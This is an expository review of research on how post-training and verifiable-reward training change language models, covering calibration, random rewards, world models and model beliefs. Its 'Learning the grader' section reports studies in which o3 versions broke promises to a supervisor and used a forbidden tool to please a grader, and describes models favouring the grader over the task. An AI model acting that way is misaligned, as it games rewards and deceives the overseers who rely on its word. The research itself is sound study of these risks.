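If models react differently to their own writing, we might expect them to recognize text written by AI. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six base models and their post-trained versions on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, some written by people and some by AI. It compared the models' answers with probes on their activations, using d′, which measures how well a score separates two groups. A d′ of zero is chance, and a negative d′ means that the score tends to rank the groups the wrong way round.

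The probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. For the answers, d′ was mostly close to zero or negative. Post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average, though not for every model and kind of text. In models with checkpoints for each stage, most of the change occurred while the model was learning to imitate example dialogues.

Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how the models turn what they represent into an answer. Tests with negated statements also support this, although post-training had the opposite effect on the answers. The activations of every model showed almost perfectly whether a sentence such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" was true, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected them. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers follow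 its knowledge more closely or less closely, depending on the question.

"Represent" is too strong a word for authorship, however. Simple word counts separated the texts at least as well as the probes did, so the activations may contain only the text's style and no separate record of who wrote it. Probes trained on newspaper articles even ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to the fine-tuning data of one base model. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became reversed on chat messages, so it had learned what AI-written news looks like, which is a poor guide for identifying AI-written chat.

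### Less like the people who wrote the text

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that post-trained models predicted people's responses in psychology experiments less well than their base models did in almost every comparison. They used records from experiments involving 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people.

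Greater certainty explains only part of this. After post-training, the models' top answers matched people's responses less often, which would not happen if training had only sharpened the probabilities. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models reproduce human biases, which training for correct answers then removes. Adding a participant's age, nationality and other details to the prompt made almost no difference for either kind of model.

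Post-trained models keep some of the Assistant's habits when they play another speaker in a conversation. Kang and colleagues had models play a traveller with a list of private preferences. When the other speaker asked how they were doing, the human traveller and the base model both said they were fine, thank you. The post-trained model added that it wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people.

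AI-written training data cannot be the whole cause. Yuan and colleagues prove that if a model already matches the distribution of human answers, any reward that favours some of those answers over others moves it away from that distribution. They then trained models only on answers that people had written and voted on. Unseen human answers became less probable whether the training gave more weight to popular answers, gave more weight to unpopular ones, or assigned the same weights at random. In principle, a reward could bring a model closer to people, but only by correcting exactly the differences between the model and human writers. They found no consistent sign that people's preferences do this.

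Further training on human responses can restore the match. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from some of the experiments, and it also predicted people better in experiments left out of its training data. Post-training therefore does not by itself prevent a model from imitating people.

Imitating people's ignorance seems to be harder. Kang and colleagues report that base and post-trained models both struggle to leave out knowledge that a less educated speaker would lack. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them. This is an observation about their models rather than a controlled test, but it is what one would expect if a network's knowledge of the world affects its text even when the speaker should lack that knowledge.

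## Whether rewards for correct results shift a model toward the world

In the earlier stages of post-training, people set the standard by writing example dialogues or choosing between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces their judgement with an automatic check. The model attempts a maths problem or writes code, and a program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the code against tests. An answer that fails the check gets no reward, even if it is popular. Such rewards might supply some of the ground truth that Sutton found missing from imitation. But they might only bring out knowledge the model already had, or teach it to produce what the checking program accepts.

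### The share of authors and the chance of being right

Suppose 80% of the people who write about any given folk remedy say it works, but only 30% of the remedies work, and nothing in the text distinguishes the ones that work. A network that predicts the text minimizes its loss by giving "works" a probability of 80%.

Now suppose that researchers ask the network for the probability q that a remedy works, test the remedy, and subtract the squared error from the network's reward. This penalty is the Brier score. If a share p of the remedies work, the average penalty is

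p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest at q = p. With p at 0.30, answering 0.80 costs 0.46 on average and answering 0.30 costs 0.21.

The difference arises because the network now has to predict the result of a test instead of the word a writer chose. It doesn't come from the squared error, since the cross-entropy loss would also be lowest at 30% if researchers applied it to the test results. In the honest results sections that Yudkowsky describes, the writer's word and the test result are the same.

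Most RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, without requiring the network to state a probability. The network therefore gets the highest expected reward by always giving the answer most likely to be right, even if that answer has only a 60% chance of being right. These rewards favour correct answers, but they also stop the network's output probabilities from showing how often it is right.

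Developers can pay for accuracy and calibration together. Suppose a model gives an answer that has a chance p of being right, states a confidence q, and earns 1 for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. Its average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Damani and colleagues (2025) studied calibration rewards, under which a model gains by choosing the likelier answer and stating its confidence accurately. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained models to forecast events whose outcomes had since become known. Forecasting distinguishes especially well between modeling the world and modeling the process that produced the text. If an event happens after the training text ends, no author in that text can have reported the outcome, so a model that copies authors can at best reproduce their forecasts.

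For the reason Nakkiran and colleagues give, training on text can also produce calibration if the text usually contains the right answer, as exam papers with answer keys do. Preference training can undo this calibration. Suppose a model gives its top answer to each question a probability of 80%, and these answers are right 80% of the time. If raters like familiar answers, and training on their ratings multiplies the odds of each top answer by seven, its probability rises to 97%, but the answers are still right 80% of the time.

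### How far a reward can move an answer

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the text fluent. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity that training maximizes as the average reward, divided by a constant, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. If b is the constant, the best possible distribution has the same form as in preference training:

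P(y) ∝ P_start(y) exp(r(y) / b)

The reward r is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(1/b), which is about 7.4 at b = 0.5 and 22,000 at b = 0.1.

| Right answer before training | After, b = 0.5 | After, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83% | 99.99% |
| 20% | 65% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

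The careless authors in the Canberra example fit the first row if everyone who is wrong writes "Sydney". A low temperature makes a network that imitates them write "Sydney" every time, but rewarding the right answer raises the probability of "Canberra" to at least 83%. Checking answers can therefore correct a popular mistake that choosing the most common answer would reinforce.

The last row follows because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Real networks rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero. But the formula describes an ideal end point, while actual training can only reward answers the model produces. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts.

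Clay and colleagues measured this by rewarding models for writing one exact film quotation. The reward was all or nothing, apart from a penalty for long answers.

| Model | Quotation before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

When the researchers first taught Qwen3-1.7B by imitation to write the quotation 14% of the time, the same rewards raised that rate to 98.7%. The result therefore depended mostly on how often the model wrote the quotation before the rewards began.

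On one competition problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with a success rate of 3.9%. Training it with rewards for the final answer alone raised the rate to 10.2%, while also rewarding five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A success rate of 3.9% is low but not negligible. When the researchers first trained the model never to give the correct answer, partial credit improved its intermediate steps, but it still never reached the answer. The detailed reward also contained much more information than a pass or fail, because someone who knew the solution had to decide which steps deserved credit.

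### Solutions the base model already had

The best-known evidence that RLVR mainly selects comes from giving base models more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RLVR-trained versions and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, that chance is

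1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training might then raise the first rate to 90% and lower the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate would rise from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions.

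Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Code that passes a full set of tests is even harder to produce by luck.

These results fit the table above and suggest that much of what RLVR seems to teach was already in the distribution the network learned from text. But generating a hundred attempts that include one right solution does not identify the right one, and the reward adds that information during training. To do better on new problems in a single attempt, the network must have learned some general difference between successful and failed attempts.

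That difference may not concern mathematical truth. A base model learns from text by many kinds of writer, and the reward could make it write more often like those who work carefully and check their results. This would be a change of speaker, as when post-training brings out a careful Assistant. Yue and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish such a change of speaker from better knowledge of which steps are valid.

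Yue and colleagues' findings also come from particular training recipes. The base models in their mathematics tests had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they suggest that more training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that *curriculum learning*, which orders the problems by difficulty, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, training a model to imitate a stronger one did expand the set of problems it could solve.

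### Gains from random rewards

Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math became substantially better at mathematics even when its rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Later studies reused their reward schemes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three. In the first, a coin flip decides the reward. In the second, wrong answers earn 1 and right answers earn 0. In the third, the model earns 1 for matching a wrong answer that most of its attempts gave.

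When a coin flip decides the reward, every answer earns the same reward on average, so by the formula the best distribution is the starting one. Any improvement must therefore come from the details of the training process. Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards go most often to whatever the model already writes most often. If training repeats a small set of similar prompts, these rewards can make the model more certain of its usual answers, which helps if those answers are usually right.

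They tested this with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained on 100 mathematics problems, as Shao and colleagues had found. When trained on 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. A version of OLMo 3 that received random rewards on 100 mathematics problems fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school mathematics, although its scores for general knowledge and following instructions changed by only two or three points. Since the same rewards made OLMo worse at mathematics, Qwen's gains depended on behaviors it had learned in pretraining.

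One of those habits was reasoning in computer code, which Qwen2.5-Math did more often after training on spurious rewards. The other studies disagree about how much the model had memorized. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results to test problems that had leaked into the training text, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training activates shortcuts to memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data presumed to be new to Qwen, and reports that updates from random rewards mainly change the entropy of the model's output.

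On any of these accounts, a higher score after RLVR does not show that the model learned from the correctness of its answers. To test this, researchers need to compare the model with a copy trained on random rewards, preferably in several model families.

Agents that search the web have more contact with the world than models that only write solutions, but their gains can also come from other sources. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) divided a search agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Either the trained model or its untrained predecessor filled each role, giving 16 combinations. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Answer extraction accounted for a larger share of the gain in larger models. The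 agents therefore improved mainly at using the information they retrieved, rather than at writing queries.

### A key that stops working

To test whether rewards make a model follow evidence instead of the habits in its training text, researchers need to know how strong the evidence and the habits are. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a text game in which both can be calculated exactly. The player faces an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with two tools beside it. In the normal world, the usual tool, a key, works 80% of the time. In a changed world, the key never works, but the other tool, a hammer, does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell from the message whether the attempt was unlucky or the world has changed.

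If a share v of such chests have changed, then after k failures the probability that this one has changed is

π(k) = v / [v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ]

If v is 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Switching to the hammer is better once the probability passes about 44%, so the ideal player tries the key twice before switching.

The researchers trained networks of 10.7 million parameters from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player. After each failure, the player switched with probability π(k), so how often it switched reflected the probability it assigned to the lock having changed. The networks copied the player almost perfectly. Their probabilities therefore described the locks accurately, but only because the player's probabilities were accurate.

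Reinforcement learning then rewarded the networks for escaping from the room. The table shows the hammer's share of the combined probability they gave to the two tools.

| Situation | Ideal belief that the lock changed | Before rewards | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of locks change, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of locks change, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of locks change, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% |

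The networks switched tools more often when switching was the better choice and less often when it wasn't, even though the familiar tool, the key, was the winning choice in most of the rewarded games. This closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible player. But the networks' probabilities no longer matched the chance that the lock had changed, a loss of calibration that one would expect from a reward for success alone.

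In a second experiment, most of the games came from a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, when switching could no longer help. The researchers varied how often players in the training games switched to the hammer after two failures. When this happened in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 networks learned from rewards to switch, provided the training compared attempts in small groups. When it happened in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 training runs succeeded. In those runs, the rewards reduced the network's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

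The formula for the ideal end point would not predict this fall, since the hammer was the better choice. The fall happened because the algorithm scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, none scores above the average, and the network learns nothing from the group. It can learn to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and succeeds. Meanwhile, attempts with the key keep earning rewards.

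Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict success from the expected number of groups containing such a win. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when about 35 such groups were expected, and a 90% chance when about 80 were. For the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs succeeded once they had four to eight times the training budget. At least in this game, a behaviour that rewards had seemed unable to teach only needed more attempts. This is a reason to doubt that the limits Yue and colleagues found are permanent, although a language model's problems may need far more than eight times the budget.

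The networks also learned something broader than any single rewarded action. In nearly every run, the network learned to switch for all nine of the game's tested obstacles or for none. In one case, the network never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during training, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. The networks had learned something like "when the usual tool fails, try the other one", which was rare in the stubborn players' games. Rewards can therefore give a model a better policy than most of its sources had, if those sources or the model's own variations supply enough examples to begin with.

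### What acting well requires

Another line of argument infers what an agent must have learned from how well it performs. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data if it still does well on a decision task when that process changes. This holds whatever the agent's training or architecture. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues extend the argument to goals. They show that if an agent performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step tasks, one can recover an accurate predictive model of its environment from its choices.

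An agent's choices can reveal its model of the world. Suppose an agent will push a door 100 times and must first choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most r times or more than r times. If the agent chooses well for every r, it will prefer "more than r" for low values and "at most r" for high ones. If its preference changes at 30, the door probably opens on about 30% of pushes. With enough such questions, an observer could work out the agent's estimate for every action.

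The 2025 proof assumes the agent is deterministic and can observe the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) works with average performance instead, also allows for hidden states, and describes limits on how much of the model an observer can recover.

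Applying these theorems to language models requires caution because the 2025 theorem does not cover agents that look only one step ahead, which can be optimal without a world model. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics is close to that case. Clay and colleagues point out that each new token only extends the text and that the only reward comes at the end, so the task amounts to making one choice and receiving one reward. The theorems are more relevant to an agent that has to run programs, navigate websites and recover from failures.

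The theorems also concern what an observer could extract from behaviour. They do not show that the network has separate, editable internal states for facts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how people use "world model" for many things, and how even a policy for choosing actions can be seen as containing an implicit model. In that broad sense, the chess networks would contain a model of the board even if no probe had found one.

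Developers can also train models directly on the consequences of actions, as the *Code World Model* and *Early Experience* projects did in 2025. The network has to predict, for example, what a program will output. It is still predicting text, but the text comes from a computer running the program instead of a person describing it. Each outcome then appears in the text as often as it occurs, so the gap in the folk-remedy example disappears. This training also answers part of Sutton's objection, because the network has to predict how the environment responds as well as what a person would do.

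### Learning the grader

Rewards connect a model to the world only if something outside the model determines them. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), which Zhong describes as a toy project, trained a small Qwen model using its own ratings of its answers, from 0 to 9, as the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, and the results all differed. Some models claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". The training did not push any of them toward accuracy, because nothing checked the ratings against facts.

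Even with an outside check, the reward depends on what the grader (whatever assigns the reward) accepts. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5% of problems, in a consistent pattern. A model that always gives the true answer gets 95% of the available reward, while one that predicts the key gets all of it. Christiano and colleagues described the same problem with human labels, where mistakes favour a model that simulates the labellers. So rewards can favour a model of the grader, as well as a model of the world or of the author.

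A network can acquire habits that earn rewards, such as checking its arithmetic, without representing the reward. And if the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves like one that aims to do the task. To tell these models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

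They used synthetic documents, the method that Slocum and colleagues had tested with hot ovens. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure was the difference between the copies:

gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

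The documents gave the grader and the users opposing preferences because a helpful model told only that the grader liked a style might conclude that users liked it too. Other pairs of documents replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It did so every time on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

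They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preferences more. Their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to every authority.

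In a further test, the documents set completing a task against honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The rates at which it broke the promise were:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

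In both columns, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version therefore broke far more promises when leadership wanted honesty than when leadership wanted the task finished. In one example, it recalled both preferences in its written reasoning and chose the grader's.

Højmark and colleagues examined whether later versions absorb documents better, or remember them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither explains the change. But the increase was smaller or uncertain on some kinds of coding task, and the documents were written to make the grader's preferences prominent. So the size of the gap is a poor guide to how often o3 would break a promise in ordinary use.

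Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit. Anthropic also reported that suppressing a representation of the grader in the model's activations changed its behaviour and lowered its rewards in training. This effect meets the standard for showing that the network uses its model of the grader. It is also more direct evidence than written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined an action.

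A grader is part of the world, so learning about one improves a model's picture of the world. But what the model has learned about the grader may determine its output, much as Karvonen's chess network played badly when it inferred that the players were weak. A coding model could represent that a program is faulty and still submit it because it predicts that the tests will pass, and better knowledge of the facts would not prevent this.

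RLVR does not always produce the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on public versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect.

How varied the training is may help explain such differences. Suppose a trick for one type of task raises success on that type by 20 percentage points, while working out what the grader checks raises success on every type by one point. If training uses only the first type, the trick helps 20 times as much. If training uses 100 types equally, the trick adds an average of 0.2 points, while working out what the grader checks still adds one. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely for this kind of reason.

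The formula for rewards also shows how a trait can spread without being the target. Let z be 1 when an answer shows the trait and 0 when it does not. As the penalty b weakens, so that 1/b rises, the average of z changes at the rate

Cov(r, z)

the covariance between the reward and the trait. A trait that goes with success becomes more common even if it contributes nothing to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a relation of this type, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its toy model, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that was correlated with quality rose and one that was negatively correlated fell. If no action showed the trait, it could not change, just as an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

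Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with equal computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Comparing o3 with Olmo 3 cannot test this, because they differ in too many other ways. A better test would be to train one copy of a base model on a narrow set of tasks and another on a varied set, with equal computing power, and apply Højmark and colleagues' measure to both.

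## Whose beliefs a language model's statements express

Anyone who says that a model lied or made an honest mistake assumes that it believes something. That assumption is hard to apply in the example that opens Sturgeon and colleagues' study of role-play, where a language model states that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, speaking as Aristotle, asserts the opposite.

If the network tracks only authors, the first answer expresses the opinion of a well-informed modern speaker and the second that of an ancient one. Neither opinion is more the network's own than the other. But if the network also has an internal state that marks the Earth's motion as true whoever is speaking, and this state affects what it writes, the state would be a candidate for a belief of the network itself. Results from truth probes mostly support this second possibility, since the probe readings change much less than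 the model's words do when it plays a historical figure. Philosophers disagree about what else a belief requires, and about whether it would belong to the network, a single conversation, the character, or nothing at all.

### Role-play without a believer

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that neither a base model nor a chatbot built on one literally believes anything. In their view, the characters a model plays can appear to have beliefs, but the model has no true voice of its own behind them.

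Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot isn't committed to any one character, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, so it had not chosen one beforehand.

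They still distinguish three kinds of false statement, by applying the everyday terms to the character:

- A chatbot is making things up if its answer varies widely each time the user regenerates it.
- It is wrong "in good faith" if it plays a truthful character but the network contains incorrect information. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as the champions.
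- It is "deliberately" deceptive if it plays a deceiver, such as a dealer who misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. A tester who plays both buyers can expose the dealer.

The second kind is a problem for the view. The outdated information about the World Cup is in the network, so every truthful, up-to-date character it plays will repeat the mistake. An error that persists across characters looks very much like a false belief of the network. Shanahan and colleagues could reply that a believer must also act on its own behalf, and they deny that the network does. But they concede that the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does matters less once a chatbot can send emails or spend money.

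Their argument also concerns base models, and they warn that the distinction between the network and its characters may start to break down after fine-tuning. Post-trained models sometimes seem to settle on an answer before writing it, as G. and Lindsey found when they asked Llama to think of a food.

### A name for Robespierre

Gopnik's comparison of language models with libraries also implies that the models have no beliefs of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that if a model only passes on what people have written, as a library does, its words can have meaning only in a derivative sense, like those in a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare.

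Lederman and Mahowald think the library view can explain new sentences, which might seem to refute it. A simple program that swaps names in existing sentences could print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, but it is meaningful because its name and structure both come from text that people wrote. Language models do something similar on a larger scale. They write intelligible text because their training text is intelligible, and would presumably write gibberish if trained on gibberish.

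What new names refer to is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, in which case it could not have inherited that reference from the training text.

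A defender of the library view might look for the missing intention in some other person. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated answers in post-training.** They expect that models without this training could also do the task.
- **The developers.** The maker of a thermometer gives meaning to readings that nobody has ever thought about. But another team could have built the same network just to measure the probabilities of sentences.
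- **The user.** A program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising candidate, but a reader could also find meaning in letters that the wind had drawn in sand.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this also predicts its answers to further questions about her. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this theory some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs. They leave open how reliably models can do such tasks, and a critic could deny that the new name refers to anyone.

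Even if the argument succeeds, the intention could belong either to the network or to a quizmaster the network is playing.

### Reference without belief

The model's words could also be about the world even if nothing in the machine believes them. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word's history may be enough for it to refer to something. If so, "the Sun" in the Aristotle answer refers to the Sun, and the answer is false no matter whose belief it expresses.

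They leave open whether a speaker must at least implicitly intend to use words as its community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them. If they are right, the Aristotle answer is neither true nor false. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a middle position, denying that a model's names belong to human chains of communication but holding that its outputs can still be true or false.

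This dispute concerns what a sentence is about. Even a full account of reference would not settle whose belief the sentence expresses, because a person can read a false sentence aloud without believing it.

### Standards for a belief inside the network

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal state should meet, each to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

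- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly be right about settled facts that the network has had every chance to learn. An interpreter of an unknown language starts in a similar way, by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining.
- **Coherence.** It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and should also work for combinations of statements.
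- **Uniformity.** Researchers should be able to read it in the same way for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The network should rely on it when it writes. If researchers edit the state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, the model should give worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

Use is the hardest to test, because true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things.

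None of the four standards concerns who is speaking. As Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, a state that tracks common belief instead of truth can pass tests of accuracy and coherence. Such a state might also meet the other two standards. It therefore makes sense to add a fifth test, in which researchers keep the statement fixed and change the speaker. If a state represents the network's own belief, it should not change with the speaker.

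The evidence on this test conflicts. Sturgeon and colleagues found only small changes with most kinds of role-play. But *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites a study by Lampinen and colleagues in which a direction that separated true claims from false ones depended on the persona.

The same test can show whose belief an edit changes. Suppose researchers edit a network so that the Assistant names Sydney as Australia's capital. If a careful geographer in a story still names Canberra, the edit has changed only one character's opinion. If the geographer now also names Sydney, and the network treats a tourist as mistaken for naming Canberra, the edit has changed something the characters share.

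### Sixteen questions about one case

An interpretationist can look for beliefs in behaviour alone. In Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the test is whether a single number, read as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
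- whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is the werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result

For each case they used 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. Some decisions were bets that gained r points if the event occurred and lost one point if it did not. With a degree of belief z, the expected gain is

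rz − (1 − z)

which is positive when z is above 1/(r + 1). A model that thinks kidney disease 40% likely should therefore accept a bet that pays two points, where the threshold is 33%. It should also recommend a test if the prompt makes a missed case twice as costly as a needless test, because the threshold is the same.

Smolin and Wilder did not assume that models follow these rules exactly. For each decision they fitted

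log-odds(yes) = α + β × log-odds(z)

where β must be positive, so that "yes" becomes more likely as z rises. They then inferred z for new cases from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95. This score measures how often the predictions put cases in the right order, and 0.5 is chance. A second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

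Weaker models were much less predictable, treated equivalent prompts differently, and often required more certainty to act when the decision was a bet. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether such beliefs belong to the network or to one run of it. They had two models reason about the same case several times and collected several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which reasoning came before, so two runs of the same network can reach different beliefs about the same patient. But answers from one run still helped to predict answers from another.

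### Coherent opinions that belong to nobody

These results are good evidence that capable models behave as if they had degrees of belief, but a model playing any consistent character would produce the same pattern. If Aristotle is 99% sure that the Sun circles the Earth, he should give a 1% probability that it doesn't and accept almost any bet that it does. A network that plays him well would score highly on Smolin and Wilder's test, and the degree of belief they inferred would be Aristotle's.

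The number need not even belong to one character. Suppose that 70% of authors are 98% confident that Canberra is Australia's capital, and the other 30% are 40% confident. The average confidence is 0.806 for Canberra and

0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.194

for every other answer. These add up to 1, as the rules of probability require, although none of the authors is 80.6% confident. Any weighted average of coherent opinions is coherent in this sense.

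Smolin and Wilder compared pieces of reasoning, not characters. One could extend their method by giving the same model the 16 prompts once as the Assistant and once as Aristotle. On questions where the two should disagree, a separate number for each character would probably predict the answers best. That result would show that the inferred beliefs vary with the character, though the network could still have a view of its own that neither set of answers revealed.

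### The network, the conversation or the persona

The network is the obvious candidate for what holds the knowledge that every conversation shares, such as facts about the Earth's orbit. According to Beckmann and Butlin, however, the philosopher David Chalmers denies that people talk to the network, because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and its behaviour varies too much between contexts for it to have one set of beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that its behaviour is too varied to predict by attributing one set of beliefs to it.

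Goldstein and Lederman, who are interpretationists, attribute beliefs and desires to virtual instances. A virtual instance is the network as it runs in one conversation, whichever computers run it. They predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals in the prompt. Chalmers prefers to attribute beliefs and desires to a "thread", which continues even if the service switches to another model partway through the conversation.

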